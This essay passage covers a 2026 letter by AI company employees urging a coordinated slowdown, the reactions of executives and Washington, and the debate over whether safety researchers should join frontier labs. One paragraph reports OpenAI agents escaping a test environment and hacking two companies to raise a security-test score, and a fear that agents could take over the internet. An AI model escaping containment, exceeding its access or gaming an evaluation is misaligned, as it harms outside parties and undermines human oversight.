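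Some employees clearly wanted more than the letter asked for. In a personal comment beside it, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. OpenAI had endorsed neither, so these comments are better evidence of independence than the text the company approved.

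### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signers when it came out on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. By 2 August it had 1,324 signers, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Sutskever was one of them.

Some signers were unusually senior, including Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. But many were not executives. At least five OpenAI signers had "pretraining" in their job titles, and Anthropic's signers included a recruiter and sales staff. Coxon signed six weeks before resigning. Joel Pobar, one of the engineers who had left Anthropic for Meta, also signed, which suggests that moving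 to Meta is not a sign of indifference to the danger.

Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Trask of the share of staff who had signed by the first evening:

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

Trask counted signers by searching the letter's web page for each company's name, so the figures are rough. The share for Google DeepMind is too high, because some of Google's signers worked in other divisions, such as its cloud business. Some people who didn't sign on the first day may have agreed with the letter but been on holiday or preferred to stay out of politics.

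Anthropic may lead because it employs more worried people, or because its chief executive's signature made it easier for staff to sign. Both are probably true. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but Mowshowitz mentions no endorsement from Google or Meta, so the 253 Google and Meta employees who signed at launch had less assurance that their employers approved. They could still point to the senior colleagues on the list, and Hassabis had already supported having the ability to slow down.

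Almost a quarter of the signers, 267 people, were anonymous. Some may have wanted to avoid online abuse or visa trouble. But they still hid their names on a letter whose signers included some of the most powerful people in the industry, which suggests that far fewer people would have openly signed a letter with a less welcome demand.

### Did the staff move their bosses?

*Pacing the Frontier* was hardly a rebellion against OpenAI or Anthropic, although in October *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers as leading a rebellion at their companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He had also discussed the need to slow AI with White House officials.

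Anthropic's leaders had changed their position before the letter was published on 28 July. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. That month, Amodei also argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency rules for AI companies were no longer enough. The letter can't have caused these changes, though employees may have pressed for them in private.

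Executives and staff then both had a reason for alarm. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

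Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that linked to the employees' letter and took its central phrase from it, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that a similar group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

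Amodei proposed three steps: having outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, coordinating between companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, since it could do that alone. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reports that Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

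Amodei did not give pressure from staff as a reason, but executives rarely do. His essay came four days after Coxon's resignation, and other senior people were having doubts too. Hours before Coxon's posts, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, wrote that "for the first time" he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quoted him in its summary of a CNN report on how much leverage AI engineers have. Lambert's *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) argued that Coxon's posts spread so far because the Hugging Face attack and other events that year had already made people outside the industry take AI more seriously.

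The timing suggests that faster progress and the Hugging Face attack influenced staff and executives at the same time, and that Anthropic's leaders welcomed a demand they had already made. The letter probably still mattered, because companies that are afraid to slow down alone need to know whether their rivals feel the same. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. An executive at OpenAI could now point to hundreds of people at Anthropic and Google who had publicly asked for the same thing. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI after losing trust in its leaders, became more optimistic, largely because of the letter.

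### What Washington did

President Trump's first response was hostile. On 20 September, *First Came Space Force. Now Prepare For AI Force* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that Trump said he would "not stand by" while the radical left called for the destruction of AI. He promised an "AI Force" and a new official to lead it.

The government was more cooperative later that month. The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by companies, encouraged them to let in outside evaluators. A hotline could help the two governments manage an accident, but they couldn't use it to verify that either had slowed down. The signers of the July letter therefore got only a small part of what they asked for, and the September summit and Amodei's essay may have contributed more to that than the signers did.

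On 30 November, in the same essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. The law would also set a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace frontier development as a whole. This proposal is the source of the 60 to 90 day waits between models whose effects forecasters had estimated.

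Amodei also opposed using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter ones. Under his proposal, companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points. These provisions are hard to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic, because an established company would normally prefer one national rule and a shield against lawsuits.

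The proposal is much stronger than the employees' letter, since binding limits would affect companies at once, but it is also narrower. The signers asked for an international effort. Lifland objects that Amodei rarely mentions international coordination and seems to think a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, but Amodei still rejects a pause. Gao and Carroll's comments in July were thus closer to Lifland's position than to any chief executive's.

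*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Congress had only just received it in early December, so it is too early to say whether the July signatures helped the proposal.

### How much does a signature cost?

A letter that asks the government to act requires very little of its signers, who can keep training better models after they sign. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, said that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and "right now I kind of wish it was harder", but he did not say he would stop looking for them.

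*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raised a similar objection to Amodei's September essay, pointing out that the company asking for a slowdown was winning the race and preparing to go public. A newsletter about the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), added that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf also argued that evaluators inside a company would achieve little unless the government could impose serious penalties, as it can on banks.

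Defenders can reply that the signers own shares in the companies they want the government to be able to slow. People who ask for something that could make them poorer deserve more attention than people who ask for a subsidy, but how much more depends on what each signer expects to lose. To use invented figures, suppose an engineer has $5 million in shares, and a law that slowed AI would cut their value by a fifth, or $1 million. If one signature raises the chance of such a law by 1 in 100,000, signing costs the engineer $10 on average. If 1,300 signatures together raise the chance by 1.3 percentage points, each signer stands to lose $13,000 on average. The group is therefore asking for something expensive to its members, although each member's own decision to sign adds only $10 to that expected loss.

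A slowdown might not lower the value of the shares. If every company had to slow down equally, the leader could keep its lead while spending less to compete, and investors might welcome a lower risk of disaster. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. This weakens the argument that signers were sacrificing their own interests, especially for Anthropic's staff, who supplied nearly half the signatures.

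The letter may be most valuable as testimony. Lawmakers can't see what happens inside AI companies, and they have heard for years that warnings of catastrophe are marketing. Now more than a thousand employees of competing companies, including people who train the models, have told lawmakers that the pace is a problem. One reader of Mowshowitz's article, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found such letters extremely useful because they give officials political cover to act. Another doubted that this one would work and compared it to physicists' appeals against nuclear weapons. In July 1945, 70 Manhattan Project scientists petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb unless Japan had refused public terms of surrender, but he probably never saw the petition.

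The second reader thought employee letters succeed when they put pressure on management, and gave Altman's return as the example. AI researchers could apply similar pressure over safety, for instance by refusing to start a training run until outside evaluators had approved it, but no large group of them has done so. Mowshowitz thinks they will probably lose their leverage over time, and urges them to organise now. Each year, a threat to quit matters less to a company whose models already write most of its code and do a growing share of its research.

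## Would safety-minded researchers do more good elsewhere?

Safety-minded researchers who do capabilities work would probably do more good outside the frontier AI companies. This is much less clear for those who do safety work, especially if the company would struggle to replace them. Even if executives' warnings draw safety-minded researchers into these companies, the harm depends on what those researchers would otherwise have done and who would have taken their jobs.

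### A model of one person's decision

Suppose an AI company offers a researcher a job, and someone else will take it if the researcher refuses. The effect of accepting is

net effect = (s1 − s2) − h(c1 − c2) − o

Here the recruit would contribute s1 to safety and c1 to capabilities, and the replacement would contribute s2 and c2. Each unit of capability does harm h, and o is the good the recruit would have done outside the company. A positive result means accepting the job does more good than refusing it. The table shows three invented cases, all with h = 1 and o = 5.

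| Recruit | s1 | s2 | c1 | c2 | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher with a good replacement | 10 | 6 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Safety researcher with a poor replacement | 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | +3 |
| Pretraining researcher | 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 | −6 |

The two safety researchers do identical work and differ only in who would replace them. Joining does harm if the replacement would contribute more than 5 to safety, and good if less.

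Speeding up AI accounts for 2 points of the pretraining researcher's harm, and the outside work they gave up accounts for 5. If they would otherwise have worked at a bank, o would be zero and the result would be −1.

A company short of talent may leave the job empty, which makes s2 and c2 both zero. The safety researcher then scores +2 and the pretraining researcher −14, so a shortage of candidates makes taking a capabilities job much more harmful.

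The replacement might also have left useful work at a nonprofit to take the job. The outside community would then lose someone whichever of the two the company hired. Suppose the replacement's work at the nonprofit is worth 4. If the first safety researcher accepts the job, the replacement stays at the nonprofit, so the first researcher's score rises from −1 to +3.

The model leaves out the credibility that a respected researcher lends to a company and how a job can change someone's beliefs. It also omits later influence, such as a promotion to a powerful post or a resignation that makes the news. People disagree about the inputs, too. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless will set s low and h high, and will advise almost everyone to stay away.

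### Is "someone else would do it" a good excuse?

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), from the career advisers at 80,000 Hours, disputes the excuse that someone else would take the job anyway. It argues that a job offer is a reason to think you would do the work better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so another able applicant means more work gets done. If the work is harmful, both points make taking the job worse.

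The same reasoning makes safety jobs more valuable, since a safety researcher who gets an offer is probably better than the runner-up too. The organisation's advice therefore depends mostly on the job. It recommends considering alignment research, information security and work on safety frameworks. It suggests avoiding the vast majority of other jobs, including sales and human resources, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping the company succeed. It considers scaling up models the work most likely to speed up AI, and fine-tuning them less likely to do so.

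One of 80,000 Hours' anonymous advisers was less worried about capabilities work. The adviser argued that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field, while the experience might make that person far more useful to safety later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions. The fraction is also misleading, since few of those authors were training frontier models, and a strong researcher on a frontier company's pretraining team probably adds much more to capabilities than the average author.

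Critics sometimes apply similar reasoning to safety work. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one more safety researcher wouldn't much improve the odds of a good outcome, because no company has a workable way to align AI smarter than people. By the same logic, one more capabilities researcher might hardly matter either. A critic can answer that speeding up AI by a day always leaves one day less to prepare, whereas alignment research that falls short of a solution may be worth nothing. But partial progress could still help people notice a dangerous model in time.

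80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) explained that events since the first version of the organisation's article on these jobs in 2023 had made it more concerned about people working for frontier AI companies, though it still thought some should. Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated", which is reasonable but leaves applicants to estimate the hardest quantities themselves.

### The case for leaving

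Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, did much of the research that made modern AI possible. On 8 October 2026, he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an appeal to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He asked them to consider whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards disaster.

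Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, since employees have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to improve things. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He doesn't expect enough government regulation in time. He also rejects the argument that an American company must win the race before China or a less moral rival does, because he thinks no country or company is ready to safely build the AI they are racing to build.

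He supports this with his own history. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he assumed that others would solve any serious problem in time. He stopped believing this after ChatGPT came out. His account is evidence that an intelligent, well-meaning researcher can reason badly about the value of their own job, but it doesn't show that those who stay today are making the same mistake.

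Bengio is also recruiting. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes in his letter that LawZero and groups like it lack "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. If each researcher cost an invented figure of $500,000 a year, including computing power, that would pay for 80 researchers for five years. Someone who wanted to leave Anthropic but keep doing technical research would therefore have another place to do it.

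LawZero might not succeed. Anthropic had raised about 700 times as much money by October 2026, and critics of LawZero's approach argue that frontier models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that its system may arrive too late to matter. LawZero is also building AI, so researchers who leave an AI company to join the nonprofit could still add to capabilities.

Daniel Kokotajlo gives a different reason to leave, which he calls "moral debt". According to 虎嗅网's summary of his New York Magazine interview, he had talked to people at Anthropic since it was founded and kept hearing the same plan. They would become powerful, important players in the industry, then use their power and credibility to do good, for example by getting governments to regulate AI well. But they gain that power by building the technology they consider dangerous. The harm comes first, and they will have a reason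 to postpone the good for as long as a competitor keeps building.

Joining a frontier lab may still be worthwhile, even if the harm comes first. A researcher who does 6 units of harm a year for five years, for a chance to do 100 units of good later, does more good than harm on average if that chance is above 30%. Nobody can estimate such a chance well, and someone who wants the job has a reason to guess high.

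Anthropic can point to some benefits for safety, such as the access it gave METR and Amodei's proposal for binding rules. It is harder to know when to expect more, including a decision to stop development. An interviewer asked Holden Karnofsky when he would stop if he ran an AI company. Speaking only for himself, he did not name a level of ability. He said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would want to know whether a pause would persuade governments or other companies to act, or whether they would dismiss it and carry on. This is sensible, but it means that outsiders can't tell in advance what would make an executive like him stop.

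### The case for joining

Joe Carlsmith answered many of these objections in his 2025 essay on leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, about a year before Bengio wrote. Carlsmith thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try. He joined anyway, because he thought Anthropic might be where he could help most.

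Designing Claude's character raises both philosophical and technical questions. Carlsmith had spent years writing about both, so he may have been hard to replace. He took seriously the objection that most of the danger comes from AI that disobeys its instructions, in which case better instructions would help little. He had studied AI companies from a distance and also expected to learn how they really work, and he would keep that knowledge if he left.

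Carlsmith's tentative view was that Anthropic does more good than harm. A frontier company can study the newest models, show the world how they misbehave and set an example for the industry, and he thought Anthropic unusually likely to do so. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he noted that a fair comparison has to include what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If hundreds of them would have been doing good safety work elsewhere, the comparison could favor a world without Anthropic.

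He also argued that someone can do good inside a company that does harm overall. This is true, for example, of a safety researcher whose replacement would do the job poorly, but it doesn't support someone whose job is to make the models stronger. Carlsmith was also wary of arguments that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would badly hurt the company, which is when Kokotajlo's debt would come due.

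Even a safety researcher with no real power might be useful inside an AI company. In an online exchange with Remmelt Ellen, a defender of such jobs argued that capabilities researchers would take the danger more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried. The defender added that employees can watch what a company is doing and expose reckless behaviour. Ellen thought the value of such jobs depended entirely on whether these employees would become whistleblowers, and could not see when they would resist if they never did.

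The advice from 80,000 Hours is also one of the clearest links between executives' warnings and recruitment. As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours tells people worried about catastrophe that it is much better to work for a company that acknowledges the risk and has teams to address it, and contrasts OpenAI, Anthropic and, to some extent, Google DeepMind with Meta. A reader who follows this rule will favour companies whose leaders warn of catastrophe. But in the same article, 80,000 Hours advises readers to look for costly evidence, such as large spending on safety, and not to rely on what a company says. The warnings may therefore lead applicants to consider a company without being enough to make them choose it.

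### Should the safety community treat AI companies like oil companies?

In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a "fossil fuel community" that welcomed Exxon and Greenpeace equally. Their staff would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Alexander thought AI safety already worked much like this. People who feared AI were often friends with the people building it, and some of the largest safety teams were at the companies making the most powerful models.

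Despite the joke, Alexander mostly defended the arrangement. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The lead would then pass to companies such as Facebook, whose chief executive had called warnings of catastrophe irresponsible. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. He made up these dates, and admitted that the real gap might be 30 years, long enough to transform alignment research.

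Alexander also thought the safety community would lose a lot by fighting the AI companies. The companies gave safety teams money and access to the latest models, and might agree to temporary safety rules. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, but if the two sides fought, they might come to see its supporters the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

These arguments against hostility don't show that anyone should take a job. A researcher can turn down OpenAI politely, work at a university and still talk to friends at the company. Alexander's argument also depends on the careful companies staying careful after they get ahead. He recognized that they might not, since he thought OpenAI had probably started a race with DeepMind.

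The oil comparison is unfair to safety researchers in one way, because alignment researchers might make AI much safer, while an oil company's engineers can't make its product harmless to the climate. Alexander suggested the companies see the work as more like building airplanes and preventing them from crashing. But aircraft engineers know how to keep an airplane in the air, whereas Carlsmith and Evan Hubinger, who both went to work at Anthropic, say the company has no adequate plan for superintelligence.

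### Access, money and freedom to speak

Safety researchers who leave a company lose its computing power and access to its strongest models, and 虎嗅网 adds that they may hear about new developments later than their old colleagues. The loss could be severe for someone who studies how the newest models behave, but it matters much less to someone who studies regulation or can run their experiments on models that anyone can download. Outside evaluators are also getting better access, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, which weakens the case for being an employee.

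*Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns that a researcher who discovers something important about alignment at a frontier AI company could be under a strict agreement not to take it to another organisation. The discovery might then help only that company instead of every company.

Pay is much better inside frontier AI companies than outside them. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay estimated that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year in 2025. Some staff give much of their pay away. One employee explained that Anthropic matches donations of up to half of relatively early employees' shares at three to one, and up to a quarter of later employees' shares at one to one. If a later employee with a hypothetical $4 million in shares donated a quarter of them, the match would bring the gift to $2 million. That would pay ten nonprofit researchers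 $200,000 each for a year, and might do more good than the employee's own work.

80,000 Hours reports that some people stay at AI companies after they think they should leave, because their pay is high and rises the longer they stay. It has also heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety jobs to try for other roles. It advises employees to keep some savings and friends outside the company, and to be ready to quit. Researchers who have stopped worrying about AI risk may need this advice most and be the least likely to follow it, since they won't feel any need to prepare to leave.

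Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to speak before he started at Anthropic. The company would have to approve what he published about his work there, but he could write about other AI topics if he made clear that he was speaking only for himself. He would also keep its communications staff informally updated. These terms are generous for a large company, but they still restrict what he can publish on the subject he will know most about. An applicant with less of a reputation might not get them.

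### Are outside groups short of people?

The safety community outside AI companies has lost some experienced people to them, including Karnofsky, Carlsmith, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Carlsmith acknowledged the worry that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the safety community's talent. Too many people in one place could come to think alike and hesitate to criticise the company. He joined anyway because he thought his particular work would be more useful there.

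Some people also leave frontier companies to work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page for employees of those companies, gives the example of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Joe Benton's move to METR is another. These cases are too few to show which way most people are moving, and they don't show whether the groups that lost someone found an equally good replacement.

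80,000 Hours says there are many more good options outside the frontier AI companies than there used to be, and lists government institutes, think tanks, university groups and nonprofits. But some of these organizations still struggle to hire. LawZero, for example, has raised a lot of money and still needs researchers, according to Bengio's letter. If people are scarcer than money, an Anthropic employee would help such organizations much more by working for them than by donating.

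Outside groups probably lack experienced researchers more than they lack applicants. A small nonprofit can receive hundreds of applications from graduates and still have nobody to supervise them. If so, o is high for someone like Benton and low for most people starting out. A graduate who spends two years on safety work at a company and then leaves could be more useful to a nonprofit than one who applied straight away. But this only works if the graduate does leave, and 80,000 Hours warns that some employers that value independence, such as governments and outside evaluators, may be wary of former company staff who still own shares.

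Benton thinks that even holding AI progress at its present pace would be an achievement. Benton is optimistic that researchers can build the technical tools to do this, but sees a lack of political will as the larger obstacle. If that is right, another person who can explain AI to governments may do more good than another person improving tests inside a company. Explaining AI to governments requires understanding the technology, but it doesn't require thousands of chips.

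### Do ties to the companies soften criticism?

Some people who work for AI companies still describe the danger in stark terms, as Hubinger did publicly in September. 80,000 Hours also says that current OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, and that this led the company to clarify its position and make new commitments.

Ties to a company may have more effect on what people are willing to demand. Carlsmith wrote that he supported the right kind of global ban on developing superintelligence. When a reader asked why he had not signed a public statement calling for one, he said he had doubts about its requirement for strong public support, wanted to think that through first, and might still sign. His reason is believable, and several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. Other readers complained that although many Anthropic employees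 seemed to share Carlsmith's fears, the company's lobbying did not appear to reflect them.

Social pressure may soften criticism more than money does. Another Anthropic employee commented on Carlsmith's essay that the value of their shares barely affected their judgement. The employee thought other pressures were much stronger, including having a secure, prestigious job, knowing things outsiders don't, and not wanting to hurt people's feelings. A critic replied that people are often unaware of what influences them. Both could be right, and giving up the shares would not remove the social pressure.

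Jacob Coxon described how politeness can weaken a serious accusation. According to 虎嗅网, he said that if everyone is courteous enough, you can tell people you think they are about to destroy the world, discuss it gently and then hang up the Zoom call. The critic can speak freely without anything having to change afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported the week Coxon resigned that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training to investigate accidents, and were also said to be working on more powerful models.

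A company can build ties with critics it doesn't employ. Anthropic invited dozens of religious scholars to confidential meetings about Claude's moral character and asked them to sign secrecy agreements, 虎嗅网 reported, citing The New York Times. Several later said they didn't know how their advice would affect the company's decisions. Luke Burgis, a Catholic writer, declined his invitation because he suspected Anthropic wanted religious or moral credibility for a course it had already chosen. His suspicion closely fits what Philip Selznick called formal co-optation, though a company that consulted nobody would also deserve criticism.

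Career advisers have ties of their own. 80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky co-founded, and mentions his marriage to Daniela Amodei. 80,000 Hours still tells readers to avoid most jobs at frontier companies and details OpenAI's broken promises. Its conclusion might have been harsher without those ties, but readers can check its reasoning.

Some defenders of the companies think executives' warnings have made outside criticism easier. They argue that if Meta and Nvidia had led the field, its best-known executives might have told the public that extinction was science fiction, and campaigners would have found it much harder to get a hearing. Others reply that researchers would have become worried anyway once they saw what the models could do. Bengio's case partly supports both sides. He changed his mind because of ChatGPT rather than anything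 an executive said, but in his letter he used Altman's words to the United Nations Security Council, "We have a choice in front of us", to urge Altman's employees to leave.
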